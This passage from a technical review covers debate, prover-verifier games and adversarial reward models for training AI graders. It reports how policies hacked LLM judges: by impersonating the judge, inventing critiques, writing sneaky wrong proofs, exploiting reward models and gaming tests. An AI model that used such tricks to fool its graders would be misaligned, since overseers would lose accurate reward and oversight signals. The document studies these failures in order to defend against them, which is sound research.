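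This remedy works only if the judge can do the task. In Zhou's experiment, the judge could reason while the policy could not, so the judge solved 93% of the problems and the policy about 20%. On programming problems, answering first helped an 8-billion-parameter judge but made a 1.7-billion-parameter judge slightly easier to exploit, because most of the smaller judge's solutions were wrong. The method also requires answers that a program can match, so it does not apply to essays or advice.

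Replacing accept-or-reject verdicts with comparisons would not by itself have stopped the policy from exploiting the judge. Suppose a preference model has this judge assess each of two answers separately and breaks ties at random. An answer's chance of winning is then one half plus half the difference between the two acceptance rates. This is the scalar form in Formenti and colleagues' toy analysis, so the Nash policy gives whichever answer the judge is most likely to accept. After self-play, the judge accepted about 96% of correct answers and 91% of wrong ones. The average correct answer would still narrowly beat the average wrong one, but a wrong answer that the judge always accepted would beat both.

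### Debate training

Designers often want a judge to supervise a policy that is better than the judge at the task. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind studied this case in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a language model supplies the reward. The policy was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed frozen. The tasks were competition-style mathematics problems, and the judge never saw the correct answers.

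In the baseline, the policy writes a solution and the judge votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct. The reward $r$ is the share of votes in favor. In the debate version, a critic reads the solution and writes a short critique before the judge votes. The solver receives $r$ and the critic receives $1-r$, so the game is constant-sum. One model plays both roles and learns from both.

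The baseline policy soon exploited the judge. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell and the judge's verdicts became less related to correctness. It learned to insert text that impersonated the judge or the critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such text 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed informative for much longer and accuracy held near its peak.

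| Training reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| **Judge alone** | 72.6% |
| **Judge after a critique** | 74.7% |
| **Correct answers (no judge)** | 77.3% |

The two-point gain in peak accuracy closes 45% of the gap between the baseline and training on correct answers. Keeping accuracy near its peak is more useful, because designers without an answer key can't tell when to stop training. Some of the delay in exploitation may come from slower training, since debate used a quarter of the learning rate and only half of each batch trained the solver. But slower training doesn't obviously explain the higher peak, and the solver seemed to stop improving against the critic after about 40% of training.

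Kenton and colleagues also tried the approach closest to Nash learning. The judge compared two of the policy's solutions to the same problem, and the one it preferred earned a reward of 1 while the other earned 0. They hoped the judge would be harder to fool with an incorrect solution if it also saw a correct one. Instead, the policy exploited this reward faster than the baseline for the same number of judgments, because the judge chose partly on grounds other than correctness. The experiment was preliminary and didn't measure how close the policy came to an equilibrium. But a solution's expected reward was its win rate against the current policy, which is what plain self-play uses to search for the Nash policy.

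### What a critic adds to a rival answer

A rival answer gives the judge something to compare, but no evidence that either answer is flawed. Two answers from the same policy are likely to use the same tricks. If every solution impersonates the judge, the more effective impersonation wins. An answer that avoids the trick loses as long as the judge prefers answers that use it, as the good response lost to the padded one.

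A critic earns its reward by getting the judge to reject one particular answer, so it has an incentive to find what is wrong with that answer and point it out. This changes the judge's information and therefore the payoffs. Let $J(y,c)$ be the probability that the judge accepts answer $y$ after reading critique $c$. The solver then looks for

$$\max_y\min_c J(y,c)\qquad\text{instead of}\qquad\max_y J(y).$$

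Suppose the judge, seeing each answer alone, accepts an exploit 95% of the time and a correct answer 90% of the time. If the most damaging critiques reduce acceptance to 40% for the exploit and 70% for the correct answer, the solver does better by answering correctly. But if the critic can also mislead the judge and lower the correct answer's rate to 30%, the exploit is again the better choice. Debate therefore helps only if critiques that expose real flaws persuade the judge more than critiques that invent them.

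In early runs without a word limit, the critic exploited the judge's preference for longer text and won on almost every problem. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain subtle errors. Kenton and colleagues think that, without some such restriction, debate training probably leads to exploitation of the judge by default. When they weakened the judge by removing its reasoning, the critic invented quotations and the judge often accepted them. Letting the solver reply to the critic recovered much of the lost accuracy. They also describe concurrent work by Wells and colleagues on an easier dataset, in which accuracy rose but critics increasingly exploited the judge with spurious objections.

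The critic had to learn alongside the solver because preliminary runs with a frozen critic did no better than the baseline. A judge that answers each problem before grading would have been a poor substitute. It solved 67% of the held-out problems on its own, so it would have rejected many correct solutions from a policy that solved 75%.

### How to test a Nash solver directly

None of these experiments combines an exact equilibrium, strong pressure on the preference model and a hidden check on the answers. Researchers could combine all three using the materials from Hosseini's and Zhou's studies. For each mathematics problem, they would assemble a pool of correct answers, ordinary wrong answers, and wrong answers from a policy trained against the judge. A preference model would compare every pair in both orders, and a linear program would find the equilibrium. Researchers would then use the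 hidden check to measure how much probability the equilibrium gives to wrong answers as the trained policy's wrong answers make up more of the pool.

Because the solution is exact, the duality gap under the preference model would be zero, so incomplete training could not explain wrong answers. The pool would also contain competing correct answers, which the policy in Kenton and colleagues' pairwise experiment may rarely have faced. If the equilibrium still favored wrong answers, the cause would be the preference model. If it favored correct ones, direct comparison would offer some protection that self-play did not provide. Running the same test with a reward model fitted to the same labels would show whether pairwise models are easier to exploit.

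Seeding the pool with known exploits matters because finding them by sampling would take far more comparisons. A pool of 1,000 answers already requires 499,500 pairwise comparisons per problem, and the roughly 30,000 samples needed to catch a one-in-10,000 exploit would require about 450 million. A second stage could train a policy with Nash-MD on the same preference model, then train a new opponent against it to estimate the remaining duality gap.

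## Does the order of moves decide whether a grader can be fooled?

In debate training, a critic helps the judge only if real flaws persuade the judge more than invented ones. Complexity theorists have long studied graders that meet a stricter standard. In an *interactive proof*, a powerful but untrusted prover argues that the answer to a yes-or-no question is "yes", and a weaker verifier decides whether to accept that claim. The verifier is *complete* if some prover can convince it of every true claim, and *sound* if no prover can convince it of a false one. A policy trained against a frozen verifier with both properties could not earn reward by arguing for something false.

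Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, tried to get neural networks to find such a verifier by playing a game. The prover plays the policy's part and the verifier the grader's. For a question $x$ with true answer $y$ (1 for yes, 0 for no), the prover sends a message $z$, and the verifier gives a probability $v(x,z)$ that the answer is yes. Each player minimizes a logarithmic loss:

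$$L_V=-\mathbb E\big[y\log v(x,z)+(1-y)\log(1-v(x,z))\big],\qquad L_P=-\mathbb E\big[\log v(x,z)\big].$$

The verifier earns reward for answering correctly, while the prover earns reward whenever the verifier answers "yes", whether or not the claim is true. Their incentives therefore conflict only when the claim is false.

### Eight orders of play

A strategy in this game is a whole network that must handle any question. The players may choose their networks simultaneously or in turn, and the question may appear before, between or after their choices, which gives eight possible orders. In the table, equilibrium is *necessary* if every complete and sound pair of strategies is an equilibrium, and *sufficient* if every equilibrium is complete and sound. The results assume that the available verifiers include a perfect one.

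| Order | Necessary? | Sufficient? | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Verifier, prover, question** | Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| **Verifier, question, prover** | Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| **Both together, then question** | Yes | No | Verifier may ignore the prover |
| **Prover, verifier, question** | No | No | Prover conveys nothing |
| **Prover, question, verifier** | No | No | Trivial verifier |
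| **Question, then both together** | No | No | Trivial verifier |
| **Question, verifier, prover** | No | No | Trivial verifier |
| **Question, prover, verifier** | No | No | Trivial verifier |

When the verifier leads, it can choose the perfect verifier and expect a loss of zero, because the prover will respond by proving the true claims and cannot get the false ones accepted. Any other verifier has a positive loss, because it either rejects some true claim whatever the prover sends or accepts some false claim when sent the right message, and a best-responding prover will send that message.

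This argument has a small gap when the prover must choose its network before seeing the question. Against a perfectly sound verifier, the prover's loss on every false claim is infinite, so its average loss is infinite whatever it does, and it has no reason to prove the true claims. If the verifier gives every answer a probability of at least, say, 0.1%, all the losses are finite and the incentive returns. Anil and colleagues smooth the verifier's outputs in a similar way during training.

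If the players choose simultaneously, a complete and sound pair of strategies is still an equilibrium, since neither player can gain by changing alone. But so is a pair in which the prover sends meaningless messages and the verifier ignores them. The prover gains nothing from sending informative messages if the verifier ignores them, and using meaningless messages doesn't help the verifier.

If the verifier knows the question before it chooses, it can pick a network that always gives that question's answer. It then has zero loss without learning to check anything, so equilibrium is not sufficient for a complete and sound pair. The table also lists equilibrium as unnecessary in these four orders, as Anil and colleagues do, but this seems too strong. A complete and sound pair still gives the verifier zero loss on every question, and the prover can't change the verdict by deviating, so the pair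 is an equilibrium here too.

### Why a prover that leads conveys nothing

Suppose half of all claims are true. The prover can attach a proof to a true claim or send an empty message with any claim. The verifier moves second and learns how often claims with each kind of message are true.

If the prover proves every true claim, the verifier learns that unproved claims are false, and the prover's loss on them is infinite. Its average loss is 1.32 if it proves 90% of the true claims, 0.82 if it proves half, and 0.69 if it proves none, in which case the verifier gives every claim a probability of one half. A prover that leads therefore never proves anything. Anil and colleagues call this failure "flood-the-zone", after the propaganda tactic of spreading so much misinformation that people stop trying to tell what is true.

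The result depends on the shape of the prover's loss. Let $q$ be the verifier's probability after it reads a message. A well-fitted verifier is right on average, so the mean of $q$ is the share of true claims, $p$, however the prover behaves. The function $-\log q$ is convex, so by Jensen's inequality

$$\mathbb E[-\log q]\;\ge\;-\log p,$$

with equality only if $q$ never varies, which means that the messages carry no information. If the prover's loss were $1-q$ instead, its average would be $1-p$ under every strategy, and the prover would be indifferent between hiding and revealing.

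When a verifier must either accept or reject a claim, the prover has a reason to hide some of the truth. Suppose 40% of claims are true and the verifier accepts a claim whenever the prover's message makes it more likely to be true than false. The prover can send the same message with all the true claims and just under two thirds of the false ones. The verifier then accepts nearly 80% of all claims, although almost half of those it accepts are false.

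For the proof example, Anil and colleagues also worked out where gradient descent leads. Let $a$ be the probability that the prover proves a true claim, $b$ the probability that it admits a false one is false, and $\lambda$ the amount of smoothing. In both cases below, the verifier adapts fully to the prover's current behavior. The derivative of the prover's loss with respect to $a$ is

$$-\log(1+u)\ \text{ with the verifier held fixed},\qquad u-\log(1+u)\ \text{ with its response included},$$

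where $u=(1-b)/(1-a+\lambda(2-a-b))$. The extra $u$ is a steering term like the one in iterative RLHF. It is always larger than $\log(1+u)$, so it reverses the sign. A short-sighted prover learns to prove every true claim, since each proof gets a claim accepted. A foresighted one also counts the damage that each proof does to the credibility of its unproved claims, and it learns to prove none.

### Small experiments

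Anil and colleagues used ordinary gradients to search for a Nash equilibrium instead of training the verifier as a Stackelberg leader, which requires gradients that take a lot of compute. This search could still find a verifier-leading equilibrium, because every such equilibrium is also a Nash equilibrium. They then tested whether the equilibrium they found was a good one. In some runs, they updated the verifier five times for each update to the prover. The fast-learning verifier did no harm because the prover's gradient did not account for the verifier's response.

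One task used 10-by-10 images, each containing a plus sign in one of two colors. The verifier could see only part of the image and relied on the prover to tell it where to look. After training, Anil and colleagues froze the verifier and optimized the prover's messages against it directly. The verifier accepted every image with the right color and rejected 99% of those with the wrong color. A verifier trained with a fully cooperative prover rejected none of the wrong-color images. These results come from the best checkpoint of the best of four runs, and a failed attack doesn't prove that no successful message exists.

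### When no verifier is perfect

Real verifiers make mistakes, and many useful protocols rely on chance. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) therefore uses a weaker standard that allows some error. Let $\epsilon_c$ be the highest probability that the verifier rejects a true claim with a helpful prover, and $\epsilon_s$ the highest probability that any prover gets it to accept a false one. A protocol is *valid* if $\epsilon_c+\epsilon_s<1$. This standard can be enough because repeating a check can shrink both errors, but telling a 51% acceptance rate from a 50% one with 5% error takes about 27,000 repetitions.

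Hammond and Adam-Day argue that Anil and colleagues' result for verifier-first games fails under this standard. They correctly show that a valid pair need not be an equilibrium. They are also right that an equilibrium need not be a valid pair, as a simpler example shows, but their own example doesn't work. The prover could do better with a different strategy than the one they assign it at equilibrium.

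Suppose 50% of claims are true and easy to check, 48% are ordinary falsehoods, 1% are true but hard to check, and 1% are tricky falsehoods. A careful check accepts all true claims, rejects the tricky falsehoods, and accepts each ordinary falsehood with probability one half. Used alone, it is valid. A quick check accepts the easy true claims and the tricky falsehoods, and rejects everything else. A verifier that mixes the two to minimize its average log loss uses the careful check only 8% of the time. It then accepts 8% of the hard true claims and 92% of the tricky falsehoods, which is far from valid. Its average loss stays low despite these errors because such claims are rare.

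As a remedy, Hammond and Adam-Day replace average losses with worst-case ones, so that the verifier minimizes $\epsilon_c+\epsilon_s$ and the prover minimizes $\epsilon_c-\epsilon_s$. They prove that a protocol is then valid if and only if it is an approximate verifier-leading equilibrium. This result depends heavily on the approximation, since they set the verifier's tolerance so that any total error below 1 qualifies. The theorem comes close to restating the definition of validity, and it doesn't show how to minimize a worst-case loss over questions that nobody has sampled.

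The multi-round protocols also let the verifier ask questions over several rounds, which in theory allows it to check much harder problems. In the main experiment, GPT-4o argued about whether a Python program was correct, and the smaller GPT-4o mini judged. Half of the programs contained a subtle bug. The multi-round protocols improved accuracy by about 11% over a verifier trained alone. Part of that gain came from a weak baseline, because a better training method made the lone verifier much more accurate. None of the training used worst-case losses.

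### Helpful and sneaky provers

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) applied the game to language models in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*. Their prover wrote solutions to grade-school math problems in one of two roles. In the helpful role, it was rewarded for correct, convincing solutions, and in the sneaky role for wrong, convincing ones. In each round, they trained a small verifier on samples from all the earlier provers to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, and then trained the prover against it.

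"Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs" proves that a verifier-leading equilibrium is equivalent to completeness and soundness if any solution that fits the prover's role earns more reward than any that doesn't. Under this condition, the prover's reward depends on the correct answers, so the helpful prover would learn to be right even without a verifier. The verifier's role is to make the helpful prover write solutions that a weaker model can check.

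The reward that best fits the theorem worked poorly in training. The two roles quickly developed different styles, so the verifier could tell them apart without checking the mathematics. Kirchner and colleagues got better results by giving the same penalty to every solution with a below-average verifier score, including correct ones, but this breaks the theorem's condition.

With that reward, the verifiers became harder to fool when Kirchner and colleagues attacked them with newly trained sneaky provers. After the first round, no attack succeeded within 8,000 training steps against verifiers with a hundredth of the prover's computing budget. Verifiers a tenth of that size remained exploitable until the last of the five rounds. A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust, perhaps because a prover of the same size can predict its mistakes.

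The helpful prover's solutions also became easier for people to check. Contractors who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became more accurate over the rounds. By contrast, a prover trained only for correct answers eventually wrote almost unintelligible solutions. Sneaky solutions seemed to become harder for people to catch, but this comes from a pilot study in which ten contractors saw the rounds in order, so practice or fatigue could have affected the result.

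One variant closely resembles iterative RLHF with truthful labels. The prover had no assigned role and maximized the verifier's score until its accuracy fell below 20%. The verifier then learned from the results. This drop generally took longer in later rounds, which agrees with Wolf and colleagues' finding that repeated retraining reduces overoptimization.

Training for checkability lowered accuracy. According to the summary in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026), the helpful prover solved about 60% of the problems, compared with 80% for the one trained only on correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this gap a *legibility tax*. A sound verifier never rewards a wrong solution, but it may reject a correct one that it can't follow. Its score is therefore still hackable in Skalse and colleagues' strict sense. A policy that solves every problem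 illegibly scores 0, while one that solves half of them legibly and fails the rest scores 0.5. If the verifier is also complete, however, the highest-scoring policy solves every problem in a form that the verifier can check, so exploits can't raise its score.

### Separating the solution from the explanation

Kim and Lee tried to avoid the loss of accuracy that comes from training a prover to be easy to check by dividing its work between two models. A solver is trained only for correctness and then frozen. A translator rewrites the solver's solutions so that a small verifier can check them, and is meant to keep the solver's answer. A sneaky translator, which sees the correct answer, writes convincing solutions that reach a wrong one. Kim and Lee proved that at an equilibrium in which the verifier moves first, the translator always keeps the solver's answer and the verifier is complete and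 sound. If the solver is wrong, the translator passes on the wrong answer and the verifier rejects it.

They used a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for the solver and translator and a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model for the verifier.

| Model | Accuracy on 1,024 test problems |
|---|---|
| **Untrained model** | 9.6% |
| **Solver trained for correctness** | 57.0% |
| **Solver with translator** | 56.9% |
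| **Ordinary prover–verifier game** | 22.3% |

The translator is almost guaranteed to preserve accuracy, since it is given the solver's answer in its prompt and told to give the same one. The 22.3% figure may also overstate the tax, because the ordinary prover could not reason before writing its proof, as Kim and Lee acknowledge.

Kim and Lee did not test with people whether the translations are easier to check, and their sample outputs are discouraging. In one problem, a library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the task is to find the total. After eight rounds, the faithful translator calculates that today's figure is 126 and then gives the answer, 168, without showing the addition. The sneaky translator shows the same working but answers 126. A reader would have to do the missing addition to know which answer is right.

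### What the guarantees rest on

The theorems for verifier-first games require a perfect verifier to exist, which is demanding when the verifier is weaker than the prover. Anil and colleagues simply assume that one exists. The proofs for language models place no limit on the verifier, so they also cover one that solves every problem without a prover, and they don't establish how weak a verifier can be. One alternative is to fix a verifier that is sound by design. According to *Verify to Amplify* (2026), Amit and colleagues train a prover to produce outputs that such a verifier can certify. This works for mathematics that a program can check, but few other tasks have a formal checker.

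Training also requires labels that show which answers are correct. Kirchner and colleagues used these labels to train the verifier and to calculate the prover's reward, and Kim and Lee also gave them to the sneaky translator. Without labels, a judge can end up accepting most wrong answers, as Zhou's did. Kirchner and colleagues hope that verifiers trained on problems with known answers will generalize to problems whose answers are unknown, but they used a single dataset and did not test this.

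Finally, the prover must find its best response. If a sneaky prover never discovers a trick, the verifier can reach zero loss in training and still be fooled by it. A stronger policy or a longer training run might find the trick later. This is a reason to attack a frozen verifier with far more computing power than the policy will have.

### A debate in which the prover leads

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) make the prover the Stackelberg leader in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* and still prove that it answers correctly. They posted the protocol in 2025 and corrected an error in its main theorem in July 2026.

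The protocol addresses *obfuscated arguments*. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that the product of two huge primes is itself prime. The debater splits the possible factors into ranges and claims that no range contains one. Both debaters can use a quick test to see that the number is not prime, so at least one of these claims must be false, but finding a false one would require factoring the number. In older forms of debate, an honest opponent who can't locate the flaw loses.

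Here the opponent is an estimator, which only has to give each subclaim a probability. The prover chooses a subclaim whose probability it considers wrong, bets that the probability is too high or too low, and splits that subclaim further. In the last round, a human judges a question small enough to answer directly. The payoffs are zero-sum. If neither side can tell which of $q$ subclaims is false, the estimator gives each a $1/q$ chance of being false, and the prover has almost nothing to bet on.

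The prover leads because the proof relies on an estimator that can be constructed only once the prover is fixed. An honest prover can safely commit first because it wins against every estimator. No single estimator has to beat every prover, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues construct one for each prover, as a circuit that repeatedly queries that prover's strategy. The circuit is only moderately larger than the prover if $q$ is small, but its size grows exponentially with $q$.

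The prover also needs an argument that isn't too sensitive to errors in any one part. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument $\rho$-*stable* if an error probability of at most $\epsilon$ in each subclaim changes the conclusion with probability at most $\rho\epsilon$. If two thirds of studies support a drug, a quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to erase the majority, so $\rho=4$. A proof with 1,000 essential steps has $\rho=1{,}000$, and the protocol may reject it even if it is correct.

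Under these conditions, the prover answers correctly with probability above $1-5\epsilon$ at every equilibrium in which both players are within $\epsilon/\rho^{d+1}$ of their best payoffs, where $d+1$ is the number of rounds. With $\rho=4$ and six rounds, 95% accuracy requires more precision than training is likely to achieve. Both players must be within about 2.4 millionths of their best payoffs, although the last round alone can be worth as much as 1, and the prover must have a stable argument that it fully understands on all but about 2.4 questions in a million.

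Differences in setup explain part of the apparent conflict between this result and Anil and colleagues'. Here the estimator moves second, but the final grade depends on a scoring rule and a human's judgment that are fixed before either model chooses a strategy, so the prover cannot make the grader less informed by committing first. The prover can also choose which answer to defend, whereas Anil and colleagues' prover has to argue for "yes" even when the answer is no.

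### Why foresight helps in one game and hurts in another

The freedom to choose an answer also explains most of the disagreement with the favorable case for foresighted RLHF. In that case, the policy's average score equals the average true utility of its responses, so the policy can raise its score by writing better responses. In Anil and colleagues' game, the questions determine which claims are true, so the prover can only change how much information the verifier has.

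Consider a policy that moves first, can solve at most 70% of its problems, and sometimes knows when it has failed. If its reward is the grader's average estimate, it gets 0.7 whether or not it admits its failures. If it has a logarithmic loss, it loses $-\log 0.7=0.36$ by making all its answers look alike, and an infinite amount by identifying the wrong ones. In both cases it does best to solve as many problems as it can, but it has no reason to show which answers are wrong, and the logarithmic loss gives it a strong reason to hide them. Gauthier and colleagues' result is about the average quality of the responses, while Anil and colleagues' is about whether a verifier can tell good responses from bad ones.

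The other games in which the policy leads differ in what it can influence.

| Game | What the leading policy can influence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| **Inspection game** | Whether an audit is worth its cost | Exploits just under half the time |
| **Retrained reward model with a free constant** | The average label | Maximizes what labelers value, minus the KL penalty |
| **Retrained reward model without one** | How labels on some responses affect the scores of others | May write terrible answers to inflate other scores |
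| **Prover–verifier game, logarithmic loss** | What messages reveal about the truth | Conveys nothing |
| **Prover–estimator debate** | Which answer it defends, and how | Answers correctly, given a stable argument |

Foresight is safe in these games when the policy can raise its expected payoff only by doing better work, but it becomes harmful when the policy can gain by changing what the grader checks, learns or infers.

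The order of moves also affects whether the grader still works after labeling stops. A complete and sound verifier can be frozen and still reject false claims. A grader trained as the follower may score accurately only because fresh labels keep correcting it. If the policy's right and wrong answers look alike, the grader never learned to tell them apart, and it will accept both once labeling stops.

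## Should the grader's payoff be the opposite of the policy's?

Provers and verifiers have opposed interests only when a claim is false. A simpler design makes the game between a policy and its grader zero-sum. Let $u(\pi,g)$ be the policy's payoff when it plays the mixed strategy $\pi$ and the grader plays $g$. If each player has finitely many actions, the minimax theorem gives

$$\max_\pi\min_g u(\pi,g)\;=\;\min_g\max_\pi u(\pi,g).$$

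The left side is what the policy gets when it leads, and the right side is what it gets when the grader leads. Simultaneous play gives the same value. At a Nash equilibrium the policy best-responds to the grader, so it gets at least the right side, and the grader best-responds to the policy, so the policy gets at most the left side.

Making the grader's payoff minus the policy's removes the need for commitment in the inspection game. The policy gets 1 from honest work whatever the grader does, and auditing at least half the time keeps it from getting more by exploiting, so the value of the game is 1 whatever the order of play. The policy is honest at every Nash equilibrium, because this grader would audit everything if the policy ever exploited. Unlike the original grader, this one has no reason to stop auditing to save money. The designers get between 3 and 3.5, compared with 2 at the original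 Nash equilibrium.

### When the order still matters

The minimax argument assumes that the follower sees only the leader's probabilities, so it doesn't cover the cycle with three groups of annotators, where the follower saw the leader's actual answer.

The theorem also requires that players can randomize, but training adjusts the parameters of a single network. Suppose the policy has one parameter $x$ and the grader one parameter $y$, both between 0 and 1, and the policy earns $(x-y)^2$. A grader that moves second copies $x$ and leaves the policy with 0. A grader that moves first can do no better than $y=\tfrac12$, which leaves the policy with $\tfrac14$. If players could randomize over networks, the policy would earn $\tfrac14$ whichever player moved first, but developers usually train one grader rather than randomizing over several.

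Penalties can break the equivalence too. Nash learning avoids this by adding each player's KL penalty to the other's payoff. If each player's payoff includes only its own penalty, the Nash equilibria don't change, because neither player can affect the other's penalty by changing its own strategy alone. But a leader can affect the follower's penalty, because the follower responds to the leader's choice. Suppose the policy gains $x(1-y)$ by pushing a distance $x$ against a grader of strictness $y$, the grader loses the same amount, and each player's penalty is half the square of its own variable. The Nash equilibrium is $x=y=\tfrac12$. A policy that moves first also chooses $x=\tfrac12$ if the grader's penalty is added to its payoff, but chooses $x=\tfrac13$ otherwise.

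### A grader paid to mark work down

The honest outcome in the zero-sum inspection game depended on the grader being unable to reduce the payoff from honest work, but most graders can reduce it. If the grader has an additional action that rejects everything and leaves the policy with 0, it rejects everything at every equilibrium, and the policy loses nothing by exploiting. This outcome is optimal under the grader's payoff, but it gives the designers no usable signal.

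Designers want accurate scores, and a payoff for accuracy is not the opposite of the policy's payoff. Suppose the policy's payoff is its score $r$ and the grader's is $-(r-U)^2$, where $U$ is the response's true utility. Raising the score of a good answer ($U=1$) from 0.2 to 1 increases the policy's payoff by 0.8 and the grader's by 0.64. Lowering the score of an exploit ($U=0$) from 1 to 0 reduces the policy's payoff by 1 and increases the grader's by 1. The players' interests conflict over overrated responses and coincide over underrated ones, so the game is general-sum. The order of moves therefore matters again, as it does in iterative RLHF, where the grader has this kind of payoff.

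### Anchoring an adversarial grader

An adversarial grader becomes useful if it has to lower the policy's score relative to something good. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, used demonstrations from an expert $\pi_E$. Their grader assigns a cost $c$ to each action, and in its simplest form the game is

$$\min_\pi\max_c\;\mathbb E_{\pi}[c]-\mathbb E_{\pi_E}[c]-H(\pi),$$

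where the entropy $H(\pi)$ rewards the policy for varying its behavior. Raising every cost by the same amount achieves nothing, because the two averages cancel. The grader gains only by finding something that the policy does more often than the expert. Ho and Ermon proved that if the grader may use any cost function, the policy at the solution behaves exactly as the expert does.

They also proved that the cost and the policy form a saddle point, so training a fresh policy on the final, frozen cost recovers the expert's behavior. If an expert gives answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, the equilibrium cost of each answer is, up to a constant, $-\log\pi_E$, or 0.36 for A and 1.20 for B. A policy that minimizes average cost minus entropy reproduces the 70–30 split. Without the entropy term it would always answer A, so the frozen cost recovers the expert's behavior only if the new policy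 is trained with the right entropy regularizer.

Exact matching is impractical with a finite set of demonstrations, since it would forbid everything the expert didn't do. The practical algorithm trains a classifier to distinguish the policy's behavior from the expert's and rewards the policy for behavior the classifier attributes to the expert. The classifier must detect the differences that matter. If it measured only length, the policy could earn reward by writing nonsense of the right average length. The expert also has to be good, as *Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstration* (2019) points out, because the method copies flaws in the demonstrations.

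*Adversarial Preference Optimization* (2023) adapts this idea to language models. Its reward model is trained to widen the gap between its scores for "golden" responses and for the policy's responses, while the policy is trained to close it. A constraint also keeps the reward model close to recorded human choices between pairs of responses. In practice, GPT-4 wrote the golden responses, and the reward model minimizes a ranking loss on both the golden-versus-policy pairs and the human-labeled pairs.

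The second anchor, human comparisons, was essential. An ordinary reward model was right on 63.0% of held-out human comparisons and the adversarial one on 66.7%. Without the anchor, the adversarial model's accuracy fell to 56.6%, not far above guessing, and its calibration error was five times as large. The full method also produced a better policy, which, trained with direct preference optimization, beat the starting model in 74% of comparisons, up from 69% with the ordinary reward model.

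In the golden pairs, the policy's response is always marked as worse. Most of these labels are right while the policy is weaker than GPT-4, but if the policy became better in some recognizable way, they would train the reward model to penalize the improvement.

### Payoffs for finding errors

An accurate grader has no incentive to search for responses that it would misjudge. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, train a separate generator to do this. Their method, Adv-RM, uses a target reward model $R_1$ and a second model $R_2$, and pays the generator

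$$\begin{cases}R_1(x,y)-\lambda R_2(x,y)&\text{if }R_1(x,y)>T(x),\\R_1(x,y)-C&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The threshold $T(x)$ is the average score of ordinary responses to the prompt, and $C$ is set so that missing the threshold always gives a lower payoff. The generator therefore searches for responses that the target scores well and the second model scores very low. Rewarding disagreement alone would work less well, because both models could score a response well and differ only in how well. In a synthetic test, the strict success rate was 16% with equal weights on the two models and 93% with the full method.

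The generator found crude exploits in three leading reward models. Human judges disagreed with the reward model in 100% of the sampled attacks on a 27-billion-parameter Skywork model, 83% on a 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model and 79% on a 340-billion-parameter Nemotron model. The Skywork model gave high scores to responses that repeated the prompt, the smaller Nemotron model to gibberish in the middle of a long text, and the larger one to text without punctuation.

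Formenti and colleagues turn the search for comparisons to label into a game. A leader writes a response, and a follower sees it and writes an alternative. The follower is trained to maximize the variance among five preference models' predictions about which response is better, and the leader is trained to minimize it. The game is zero-sum between the two policies, and the graders are used only to compute the payoff. People would then label the comparisons with the most disagreement. Training the leader as well as the follower seems to keep the search from degenerating, since a follower trained against a fixed leader became worse at following instructions.

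Disagreement among the five models is a moderately good guide to error. Their average prediction matched an AI judge, used in place of people, 92% of the time in the tenth of comparisons where they agreed most and 59% of the time in the tenth where they disagreed most. Training raised the share of comparisons above a fixed disagreement threshold from 10% to 34%, and the share that were both above it and confirmed as errors from 4.4% to 9.6%.

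Those figures count errors per comparison generated, but human labels are usually scarcer than comparisons. Among comparisons above the threshold, about 44% of those from the untrained policies were errors, compared with 30% of those from the trained policies. Developers could therefore find more errors per label by sampling widely from the untrained policies and keeping the comparisons with the most disagreement. The game might still be useful if it finds errors that ordinary sampling would miss and that later training would exploit. Formenti and colleagues have not yet tested whether labeling the game's comparisons makes the preference models more robust.

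### Payoffs for repairing the grader

Once a search has found errors, the grader should learn from them with an accuracy payoff. Bukharin and colleagues add about 1,000 of their generator's responses to the human comparisons, each paired with an ordinary response marked as better, and fit a new reward model. After two rounds, the attack stopped working. Policies then improved for two to three times as many training steps before they started to exploit the reward, but their best performance rose only slightly. The whole process used three times as much compute as standard RLHF.

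No person checks the new labels. The human ratings of the two Nemotron attacks suggest that a fifth of the attacks may be no worse than the alternative. If so, some of the repairs use wrong labels. The method also misses responses that both reward models overrate.

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, leave the reward model as it is and train a second grader to detect when it is wrong. A *hacker* policy maximizes

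$$R(x,y)+\lambda\log A(x,y)$$

minus a KL penalty, where $R$ is the frozen reward model's score and $A$ is the probability that an *auditor* gives to the response being genuine. The auditor's payoff is accuracy. It reads the reward model's internal activations and learns to tell the hacker's exploits from responses that people preferred.

Labeling everything the hacker writes as an exploit would again produce a grader that marks down good work. Beigi and colleagues therefore use a response as a negative example only if it outscores the human-preferred response and its activations differ from the rejected response's in an unusual direction. The usual direction is from the rejected response to the preferred one.

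After this game ends, they freeze the auditor and train an ordinary policy on the gated reward $R\cdot A^\gamma$. With $\gamma=2$, a response that the auditor considers 90% likely to be genuine keeps 81% of its score, and one at 20% keeps 4%. (The formula presupposes positive scores, since shrinking a negative one would be a reward.) These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

| | Sycophancy rate | Solutions that game the tests | Coding problems solved |
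|---|---|---|---|
| **Before RLHF** | 34.1% | 3.8% | 31.6% |
| **Standard RLHF** | 67.6% | 56.9% | 37.1% |
| **Adv-RM** | 47.6% | 36.4% | 37.3% |
| **Reward model retrained on the hacker's responses** | 43.1% | 32.3% | 36.8% |
| **Frozen auditor** | 36.4% | 18.4% | 38.4% |

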